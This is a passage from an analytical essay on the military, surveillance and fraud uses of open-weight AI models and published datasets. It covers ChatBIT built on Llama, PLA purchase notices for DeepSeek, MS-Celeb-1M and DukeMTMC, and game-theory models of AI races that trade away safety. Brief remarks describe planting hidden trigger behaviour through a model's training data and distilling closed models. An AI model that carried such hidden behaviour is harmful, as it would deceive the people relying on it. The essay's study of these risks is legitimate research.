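But the number of files doesn't measure the number of victims or images, because one model can produce thousands of pictures or none, and people also exchange models privately. Much of this collection was meant for sexual images, so the count can't be used to estimate the amount of fraud. Public records can also disappear. After 10a Labs had finished its count, an account that had published 936 copies of uncensored models disappeared from Hugging Face's listings, though other people's copies of the same models remained.

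### Official fraud figures

Official statistics measure the harm from fraud more directly, but they were not designed to identify the technology behind it. The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 lists nearly $21 billion in total reported losses. About $893 million of that, or roughly 4%, came from more than 22,000 complaints with a connection to AI.

That 4% depends on what victims noticed. Someone who sent money after hearing a cloned voice may believe the voice was real, and hardly anyone can tell whether a chatbot wrote an email. Other victims may blame AI for a fraud that people carried out unaided. The true share could be higher or lower, though the difficulty of recognising AI suggests it is higher. The figures do not distinguish open models from closed ones, and victims could not know which was used.

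Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over lost nearly $4.9 billion to fraud in 2024. They also cite figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that older people's reports of large losses to impersonators more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. Both sets of figures include frauds in which AI played no part.

The timing of such increases doesn't show that AI caused them, as phishing illustrates. Phishing reports to the FBI rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, as Heiding and colleagues noted in their 2024 paper. But the FBI's annual reports show that the number had already passed 320,000 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and that it fell below 200,000 in 2024. Chatbots can't have caused the rise, because it was over before most people had used one. The later fall doesn't show that chatbots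 are harmless, since fraudsters may be sending fewer but better emails, or victims may have stopped reporting them.

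## ChatBIT and the military use of open-weight models

A large army has far more money and engineers than a fraud gang, so it needs a free model less. The best-known case of an army's researchers using one anyway is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence that a Chinese team made from Meta's Llama. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in a Chinese defence journal in June, described the chatbot. Three of the six researchers worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

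The team wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence from public material such as news reports. Existing chatbots invented too many facts to be reliable, so the researchers collected about 100,000 dialogues on military subjects and fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on them. They gathered the dialogues online, although press reports of "military dialogue records" can suggest secret conversations between soldiers.

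ChatBIT became widely known on 1 November 2024 through Pomfret and Pang's Reuters story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The researchers hoped to explore its use in strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do, so the public evidence shows a research prototype.

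### Which Llama the team used

Zhang and colleagues say they started from "LLaMA-13B", Meta's spelling for its first generation of models. A copy of the Reuters story in Pakistan Today also refers to "an earlier Llama 13B". Other copies, such as the Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, have "Llama 2 13B", and Acen (2025) repeats this in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*.

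The dates suggest that the model was the first LLaMA. In their version of the story, Pomfret and Pang date the model's release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2's. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also calls it Llama 2 but cites Meta's February 2023 paper and a training set of one trillion tokens (fragments of text), both of which belong to the first LLaMA.

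This affects what can be concluded from the case about publishing weights. If the team used the first LLaMA, it probably got the weights through the March 2023 leak, not because Meta chose to publish them.

Cheung also found Chinese military research that did use Llama 2, which Meta published openly. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC had it choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program adjusted tactics from moment to moment. In a simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by 25% to 31%. Researchers at Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, studied whether Llama 2 could direct the simulated troops in training exercises. These papers are better evidence than ChatBIT that open release helped Chinese defence research, though they too describe only experiments.

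### The claim about GPT-4

Some reports credited ChatBIT with 90% of the ability of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when it came out in 2023. Tom's Hardware did so in the headline of *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model*. Cheung's account shows that the figure belongs to Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned LLaMA, which ChatBIT outperformed in the team's tests. Vicuna's developers had claimed about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, not GPT-4, which they used as the judge.

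Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher, apparently on scales from 0 to 100. These measures are poor at detecting false statements. If the reference answer is "The laboratory reports to the Army" and a model answers "The laboratory reports to the Navy", five of the six words match. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the style of its examples, which can raise the score without making the answers more accurate.

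In one of the team's examples, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory when asked about it, and Vicuna did not. But developers can choose examples that make their model look good, and Vicuna was a general chatbot with no training on military questions. The comparison suggests that fine-tuning on a subject helps with that subject, though it does not show that ChatBIT was good enough for an intelligence officer to rely on, or that Llama was a better starting point than a Chinese model.

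### Meta's answers and its own military exception

Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which prohibited military use and espionage. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in AI. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 dialogues a "drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that most models are trained on.

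But Pineau was comparing fine-tuning with a model's original training, which needs far more data. The ChatBIT team could use so little data because Meta had already trained the underlying model.

Meta's first answer was correct but had no practical effect. A licence restrains only users whom the developer can identify and a court can reach. The researchers had described the breach in a journal, but Meta could not recall the model or expect a Chinese court to order the Academy of Military Science to delete it. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* makes the same point about servers in other countries, and Cheung calls such licence terms "paper tigers".

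Meta's ban on military use had restrained American arms companies, which expected to be held to it, but it had not stopped Chinese military researchers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that on 4 November, three days after the Reuters story, Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. According to NDTV, the exception also covered similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

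Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* and named 14 partner companies. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. Lockheed Martin (2024) had built Llama into a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's own premises. Since some of these projects were already under way, Meta had probably prepared the announcement before the Reuters story appeared.

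The announcement weakens Meta's second answer. If Llama can help Scale AI plan operations for the Pentagon, a model of the same quality can presumably help Chinese planners, who could download each new version as soon as Meta published it. Meta could still argue that China would have managed without Llama, and later events partly support that claim.

### The move to DeepSeek and Qwen

By 2025 the PLA was mainly asking for Chinese models. The Recorded Future study *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the PLA and China's defence industry between February and late May. Some documents contained several references, so the number of purchases was lower. Alibaba's Qwen appeared much less often. A Reuters review, published in The Jerusalem Post that October, found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that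 mentioned Qwen.

The notices suggest what the PLA wanted. McFaul and Bresnick drew on thousands of them in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes others from a joint investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives.

| Date of notice | Model requested | Purpose |
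|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) | Running on a military office network, with local adaptation |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A training range for cyberattacks |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing and analysis of flight paths |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command system |

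The House committees also cite a notice dated 10 July that asked for DeepSeek on a cyber range, with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions. McFaul and Bresnick found the same two phrases in the March 2025 notice, so the two notices may concern the same project. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA has also explored running Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, another Chinese company, on isolated networks to write software and operate AI agents.

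A purchase notice shows what a unit wanted but not what it received or whether it worked. The committees, whose Republican chairmen favour tighter restrictions on Chinese models, did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of DeepSeek notices over six months on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Most of the roughly 4.5 million notices posted in that time will have had nothing to do with AI, and the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases off a public website, so the count is a poor guide to the scale of its DeepSeek procurement.

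Claims about performance are even harder to assess. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and is supposed to carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. At that rate the planners would assess a scenario about every 17 seconds, so they couldn't give each one much thought. Reuters could not verify the researchers' claim.

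Chinese military writers also have doubts. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an artillery and air defence academy who considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small unmanned vehicles. They found that the more compact V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes proposed overly aggressive targeting. Other analysts worried that an enemy could exploit the system's openness to manipulate it. Cheung and Lau described adoption as "nascent".

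Open weights suit PLA procurement because private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau examined, and a contractor can build a published model into its product without negotiating with the developer. The models can also run on networks with no outside connection. But the PLA could probably have obtained Chinese models even if they had not been published. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. From this they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a channel to each other. They did not report what the visitors discussed.

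### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US armed forces have relied heavily on closed models, and in early 2026 the Pentagon and a supplier publicly disputed limits on how the military could use them. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted four AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it feared its models could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the Pentagon's work with the company and labelled it a supply chain risk, under a law that AP said was meant to counter foreign threats. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Anthropic's Claude from its classified networks.

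An army that ran an open-weight model would not depend on a supplier's consent in this way. The University of Oxford published a commentary pointing out that the decision also caused difficulties for allied governments that had built Claude into joint programmes. These governments had no part in the dispute but might have to remove the model on Washington's timetable.

There is only weak evidence that the dispute made the Pentagon turn to open models. Open Source For You's *Federal AI Ban Pushes Defence Toward Open And Source-Available Models* (2026) reported growing interest among procurement teams, but it is a trade magazine for open-source software. According to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said engineers were working to bring several language models into "government-owned environments". That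 phrase only describes where the models would run. Their developers could still limit how they were used, as Anthropic had with Claude on classified networks.

American buyers also had few good open models to choose from. *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, found that most Chinese laboratories now publish their weights (Luong, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee concluded in November that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete with Chinese ones on price and performance. They urged the government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, which would leave the Pentagon with weaker open models or another closed supplier.

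### Surveillance and targeting

Public debate about military misuse of AI has often focused on whether a model could help somebody make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that this focus on hypothetical weapons has hidden armies' existing use of AI for surveillance and choosing targets. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Whittaker heads the messaging service Signal.

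Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. These systems used personal data to make error-prone predictions about people and places to attack, and Khlaaf and colleagues argue that they contributed to a large number of civilian deaths. The researchers acknowledge that none of the three is a general-purpose model like Llama or GPT-4, but treat them as a precedent for what armies will do with such models, and point to companies already offering general-purpose models for this use. One of these companies, Primer Technologies, advertised a system that writes targeting reports from public information, which is often wrong and which an enemy can falsify.

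Khlaaf and colleagues then argue that the usual remedies do not cover these uses. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports from developers whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, a threshold that almost no model had reached. ChatBIT was large enough for Chinese military researchers to try out in intelligence work, but it had only 13 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so a model of that size trained on a trillion tokens needs about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup>, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

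They also doubt that withholding weights would help. An adversary can train its own model on a closed model's answers (distillation), and can sometimes extract personal information from the training data by questioning the model. They propose keeping personal data out of commercial models and, if necessary, separating military systems from commercial ones completely. Published datasets of faces had raised similar worries earlier.

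A later Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), supports the point about distillation. It found that military researchers had widely used the technique, including on closed American models. Members of PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyberwarfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model for use inside military networks.

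But Khlaaf and colleagues go too far in calling restrictions on weights futile. Unit 96941 copied one narrow skill, and it needed another model to copy it into. Someone who downloads weights gets all of a model's abilities at once, and no provider can interrupt the work halfway through. The proposal on personal data would also have done little about ChatBIT, whose makers wanted answers about military organisations and equipment. It suits systems that single out individuals much better.

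### Equal access and inspection

Supporters of open models see military benefits in the same features. Clegg argued that open-source software had long helped armed forces find security flaws and make their systems work together, and that American models should become the standard the world builds on. A country without a leading AI company can run an open model on its own computers without giving a foreign supplier power over its defence. Acen writes that many Asian countries are still in the early stages of adopting military AI, so they would have more to gain from a free model than China or the United States.

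Free weights give armies access to the same models, but armies also need chips and engineers who can use them, which smaller states may find harder to obtain. The research laboratory that asked for DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B in May 2025 wanted to use them with 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which US export controls bar from sale to China. Acen also reports fears that non-state armed groups will use the same models. Equality between rivals is not necessarily safer, since some arms race theorists expect closely matched competitors to take more risks.

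Inspecting a model also has limits. An army with the weights can test a model as often as it likes without telling the developer what it is testing for. But Khlaaf and colleagues point out that somebody could tamper with a model through its training data, or plant behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. To rule this out, the army would need a record of the data and of the people who prepared it, which few developers publish. The House committees similarly warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect.

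### What China gained from Llama

The money saved by building ChatBIT on Meta's LLaMA was tiny for the Chinese state. Meta reported that training the first 13-billion-parameter LLaMA took about 135,000 hours of specialised chip time. That would cost roughly $250,000 at the rental price Kapoor and colleagues used for Llama 2, not counting staff or failed attempts. Shevlane and Dafoe would place a state with China's laboratories above the "Goldilocks zone", because it could have done the work itself.

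However, a single research team does not have the resources of a whole state. The ChatBIT paper acknowledges one grant, from Beijing's municipal science foundation, and a team of six might well have struggled to pay for such training or carry it out. Llama let this team begin sooner and at little cost, even if the PLA as a whole could have bought what Llama provided.

The ChatBIT team also had alternatives to Llama. In November 2023, seven months before the ChatBIT paper, the Chinese defence contractor DataExa released a video of a military model whose intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. Haver found a patent application from December 2024 in which Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's makers, proposed a system for writing intelligence briefs. The application lists Llama, ChatGLM, Qwen and two other open models as possible starting points. If Meta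 had not released Llama, the researchers could probably have used one of the others, with some loss of quality or time.

Llama may have helped the PLA more through China's civilian companies. When the PLA laboratory asked for "DeepSeek-70B" in May 2025, DeepSeek's only published model of that size was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had trained further on answers from its own R1. The laboratory was probably asking for a model built on Llama. The House committees warn that American companies can't easily trace Chinese models once somebody has adapted and renamed them, and Meta has the same difficulty tracing Llama in China.

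## MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and xView, datasets that reached surveillance and military work

Published datasets are even harder to trace than published weights. A face-recognition model does not come with its training photographs, so outsiders can rarely prove which ones its developer used. Developers can also train any number of models on one dataset, including later models built with better methods. And many photo and video datasets contain people who never agreed to take part.

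The uses of a dataset can change long after its release. In 2007 researchers published Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of news photographs for testing whether a program can tell if two pictures show the same person. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reports that the best program was right 84.5% of the time in 2010 and 99.9% by 2021. As accuracy improved, face recognition became good enough to sell. Only 3 of the 38 results added to LFW's website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

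### Ten million faces from the web

Microsoft researchers published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to speed up research on face recognition. It contained about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, all collected from the internet, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research. The researchers also published a list naming 1 million people they wanted programs to learn to recognise, 900,000 of whom had no photographs in the dataset.

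Despite its name, MS-Celeb-1M included people who were not celebrities. In *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021), the researcher Adam Harvey counted 798 journalists in the dataset. It also included critics of surveillance, such as the film-maker Laura Poitras, of whom it had 104 photographs.

Harvey traced the dataset's users through more than 100 research papers. Microsoft researchers in Asia wrote one of them with researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, which is under the country's top military body. It described how to work out the lighting in a scene from the highlights on a face, a method Harvey thought could help with three-dimensional face recognition.

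Four more papers came from SenseTime, a Chinese company that had supplied technology for monitoring the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. One paper described software that inferred race and features such as nose size from a photograph. Researchers at a laboratory SenseTime shared with the Chinese University of Hong Kong used Microsoft's list of names to collect about 7 million photographs of another 285,000 people. IBM, Hitachi, Canon and Huawei also used Microsoft's dataset.

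### Students filmed between classes

DukeMTMC is a set of videos from Duke University in North Carolina. On one day in March 2014, researchers there filmed about 2,000 people walking between classes, using eight cameras for 85 minutes each. In 2016 they published more than 2 million frames so that others could test programs that follow many people from one camera to the next. They named surveillance, security and sports as possible uses. The US Army paid for part of the work.

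The university's ethics board had approved a more limited project. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), the board expected the team to film in a defined indoor space and give the data only to researchers who asked for it. The team filmed outdoors and put the footage on a public website.

Carlo Tomasi, who led the project, apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the same newspaper. He wrote that posters at every entrance to the area had told people how to have their data erased, and that nobody had asked. This is weak evidence of consent, because some people may not have noticed the posters, and nobody could have known in 2014 who would download the footage.

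Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace also traced DukeMTMC through research papers. They verified 143 citations from China, 48% of the total, and 57 from the United States. The users included two Chinese military universities and four companies, Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk, that the *New York Times* had named as suppliers of face recognition to Chinese police. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) also lists papers connected with the US Department of Homeland Security and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

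Researchers most often used DukeMTMC footage to study person re-identification, which means recognising the same person on different cameras. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) attributed 56% of the papers on this task between 2015 and 2019 to researchers in China. On these figures, China's share of the DukeMTMC citations was not unusually high for the field.

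Harvey and LaPlace could find these users only because the users had published their work. A paper shows that somebody experimented with the footage, but it doesn't show that a police force or an army runs a system trained on it. Duke told the Chronicle that it had no way of knowing how people had used the data.

The marginal risk probably varied by user. A company that supplies cameras to the police presumably has plenty of its own footage, so DukeMTMC mainly let it compare its software with other people's. University teams, including military ones, had more to gain from free footage that was already labelled.

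### Why taking the datasets down failed

The *Financial Times* reported Harvey's findings in April 2019. Duke took its website down on 25 April, and Microsoft quietly removed its dataset that spring. Microsoft told the newspaper that "the research challenge is over". It also said that a former employee had run the site (Fortune, 2019). Neither Microsoft nor Duke put a notice on its dataset's page telling researchers to stop using it.

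Peng and colleagues then measured the effect of the withdrawals. They sampled 20% of the papers that cited either dataset or a derivative of it, and counted the uses in papers published in 2020.

| How the 2020 papers used the data | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| A dataset derived from it | 17 | 72 |
| A model already trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Total in the sample | 54 | 73 |

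Multiplying these totals by five gives an estimate of about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in a single year. Some of the research may have begun before the withdrawals. But the true numbers could be higher, because Peng and colleagues had no reliable way to find every derived dataset.

Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 63 involved DukeMTMC-ReID, a collection of cropped images of individual people. Its makers had apparently produced it automatically from the original dataset's labels, so it cost far less than new filming would have. It stayed online after Duke's website closed. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same three researchers noted that DukeMTMC's licence let anyone adapt and share the footage for non-commercial purposes. That condition did not exclude armies, because military research is not commercial.

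Microsoft's licence forbade redistribution, but people ignored it. In June 2019, all of MS-Celeb-1M reappeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data. That October, a face-recognition contest run by Imperial College London and the Chinese project InsightFace offered 25 gigabytes of its faces for download, and Huawei provided prize money. In November, Microsoft's own researchers published a paper using the dataset and released a smaller version of it.

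Deleting photographs also has no effect on models already trained on them. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories containing models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 18 of these had licences that allowed commercial use. A company that trained its own model on the photographs would clearly have broken Microsoft's terms. It could get much the same benefit by downloading one of these models, and the law was unclear on whether the terms still applied.

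When Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, the licence disappeared along with the website, so anyone who later found a copy of the photographs had no official place to check the terms of use.

### xView, a dataset from the military

Two American defence bodies released xView, a set of satellite images, in early 2018: the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses such images, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) explain in *xView* that most public satellite images had no labels, so programs could not easily learn from them. For xView, trained workers drew boxes around about a million objects in 60 classes, such as cargo trucks, oil tankers and helipads, over an area of 1,400 square kilometres.

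The two agencies wanted outsiders to solve a problem they had not solved themselves. The software Lam and colleagues tried, for example, was almost useless at finding huts and tents. A contest with a $100,000 prize drew more than 2,000 entries, and the best entry did more than three times as well as the government's own software, according to DIU's *xView Challenge Series*. A team from the University of Adelaide in Australia came second.

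The xView contest was officially about disaster relief, but C4ISRNET's *Finding a tent in a satellite image* pointed out that the winning programs could be retrained for soldiers and intelligence analysts, for example to watch nuclear sites in Iran and North Korea. Maxar (2018), a satellite imagery company, had trained a model on xView before the contest opened and used it to detect cars in Kabul over time. The company said this saved analysts time.

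xView raises fewer privacy problems than the other two datasets. Each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a person seen from above is only a few pixels across and nobody could recognise them. But a program that follows cars through a city can still reveal a lot about how people there live.

DIU's later contests produced clearer public benefits. Emergency services used programs from the second contest to assess damage to buildings during the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020 and the Californian wildfires of 2020. The users included the World Bank and the US disaster agency FEMA, but also the California Air National Guard. The third contest, on detecting illegal fishing in radar images, drew 1,900 registrants from 67 countries.

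Rival armies can also download xView, since DIU still offers the files. But the agencies knew when they published it that the data had military uses, and they chose what to include. The people pictured in MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC had no say in what those datasets included, and some of the military users of those datasets were foreign.

### How much research feeds surveillance

Estimates of how often computer-vision research ends up in surveillance depend heavily on the definition of surveillance. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) uses a broad definition and analyses more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at one of the field's main conferences, along with more than 23,000 patents that cited them. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), the number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related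 patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

The fivefold increase is partly due to the growth of the field, since researchers published far more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s. "Data about people" is also a wide category, which includes a driverless car detecting pedestrians to avoid them. Companies also patent many things they never build.

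Acharya and colleagues used a much narrower definition. They searched the titles and abstracts of roughly 260,000 computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019 for mentions of six tasks, including face recognition, crowd counting and person re-identification. About 14,000 papers, or 5.5%, mentioned at least one. The count leaves out general techniques such as object detection, which surveillance systems also need.

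The two results are compatible because few papers set out to improve surveillance, but inventors of surveillance systems can draw on many of the others. A researcher who publishes a general-purpose dataset therefore can't assume that it will be used only for the original project.

*The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) examined 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored three major computer-vision conferences since 2004. It found that 44% of them had documented military or surveillance ties, and about 30% of that group had not disclosed the ties publicly. A tie does not show that a sponsor used research from these conferences for military or surveillance work, because large companies do many things.

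### What outsiders can do with an open dataset

Harvey could show who was in MS-Celeb-1M only because Microsoft had published the names and photographs. Open access also exposed problems in Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had published. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane criticised its offensive labels and the lack of consent from the people in it, and MIT took it down. They also criticised ImageNet, a popular set of labelled photographs, but acknowledged that outsiders could at least examine it, unlike datasets that companies keep secret. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), this work inspired ImageNet's curators to blur the faces in it and led others to build PASS, a dataset with no people in it.

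Researchers also need shared data to check and compare results. Lam and colleagues noted that before xView, teams working on satellite images often used different datasets, which made it hard to tell whose method was better.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists MS-Celeb-1M as the source of Racial Faces in the Wild, a dataset researchers use to test whether face recognition works equally well for different racial groups. To sort the faces by race, its makers uploaded them to software run by Megvii, one of the companies Harvey had linked to the surveillance of Uyghurs. Withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M completely would have protected the people in it but also removed this test.

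### Proposals for looking after datasets

Peng and colleagues argue that creators should remain responsible for a dataset after publishing it. They recommend keeping the documentation in permanent public archives and using licences that state whether their terms also cover derived datasets and trained models. A creator who withdraws a dataset should say so clearly wherever copies remain. Conferences could require authors to list the datasets they used and check that none had been withdrawn. Luccioni and Corry (2022) propose a similar system, modelled on journal retractions.

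Such rules would be hard to enforce at present. Peng and colleagues examined how 38 datasets were managed and found that none had a permanent identifier. In 42 of 446 cases, they could not work out which dataset a paper was citing. Their proposals also depend on the goodwill of academics. The researchers deliberately leave aside malicious users and uses outside research, so a company or army that publishes nothing could ignore the rules without anyone noticing.

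For riskier data, Peng and colleagues suggest that creators decide on each request for access. Duke's ethics board had approved something similar for DukeMTMC. The university would then have had a record of who received the footage and could have refused some requests, though any recipient could still have leaked it, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA.

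## A formal model in which openness makes an arms race more dangerous

The cases so far concern people who misuse a model or dataset after it is published. Publication can also make developers less careful, because a company whose rivals can easily catch up has less time to spend on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race between developers.

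In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each decides how much safety to keep, and more safety slows it down. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then either works or causes a disaster for everyone.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
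| µ | The highest possible capability; the larger it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners |
| s | The safety a team keeps, from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI works if it wins |
| e | Enmity, from 0 to 1: how much a team minds a rival's success |
| D | The lead, or gap in capability between the top two teams (Δ in the paper) |

A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

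### How much safety the leader keeps

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and suppose the leader keeps safety s. If the other team lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − D, and it can then expect just under s − D. Overtaking therefore pays if

s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can prevent this by keeping its safety at D/e, the highest level at which its rival gains nothing by overtaking. Going lower would add risk for no benefit. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader keeps

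s = min(1, D/e),

and the probability of disaster is 1 − s. This is the paper's formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, obtained it again as a special case of a more general model. They also worked out that the second team keeps (1 − e) times the leader's safety.

With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader keeps its safety at 0.8 and the probability of disaster is 20%. If the lead were halved to 0.2 and the leader stayed at 0.8, its rival could win with safety of almost 0.6, which is worth more to the rival than the 0.4 it can expect from losing. The leader has to lower its safety to 0.4 to remove the rival's incentive to overtake, which raises the probability of disaster to 60%.

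### Changing the lead and changing what rivals know

In that example, the lead shrank, but neither team learned anything new. A release of the leader's weights can shrink its lead if the second team builds on them. A release can also bring in more competitors. If enmity and µ are both 1 and every team's capability is public, the average probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

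In the model, disclosure changes what the teams know about their capabilities, but not the capabilities themselves. In practice, disclosing information and sharing capabilities overlap. Releasing a model also discloses what it can do, because rivals can download and test it. Disclosing methods can help rivals catch up, as Grover's published code helped the Brown students copy GPT-2.

Armstrong and colleagues examined only disclosure. They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

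| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The paper's abstract says that danger increases the more teams know about one another's capabilities and their own. The third row shows an exception, which the body of the paper acknowledges. Total ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but once teams know their own capability, making everyone's public can reduce the danger if enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot compared with skill.

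This is because openness changes which races are dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks if the second team is close behind. As µ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance of a close finish.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested more sharing in some races and more secrecy in others, but noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need. In 2013 they could argue that AI researchers effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their models constantly, so the last two columns are more relevant.

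### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom, one of the three, later examined the effect of sharing the technology itself. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) mainly considers developers who promptly publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If they all had the same algorithms, only computing power and data would separate them, and more of them would be close to the front.

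Bostrom's main worry was that a leader in such a race could not pause without being overtaken. Suppose a new AI needs six more months of work to make it controllable. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and still finish first, but one with a one-month lead would lose to somebody less careful. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the AI much slower. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) similarly found that competing firms in their model are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike. But some firms may instead wait and learn from their rivals' experience.

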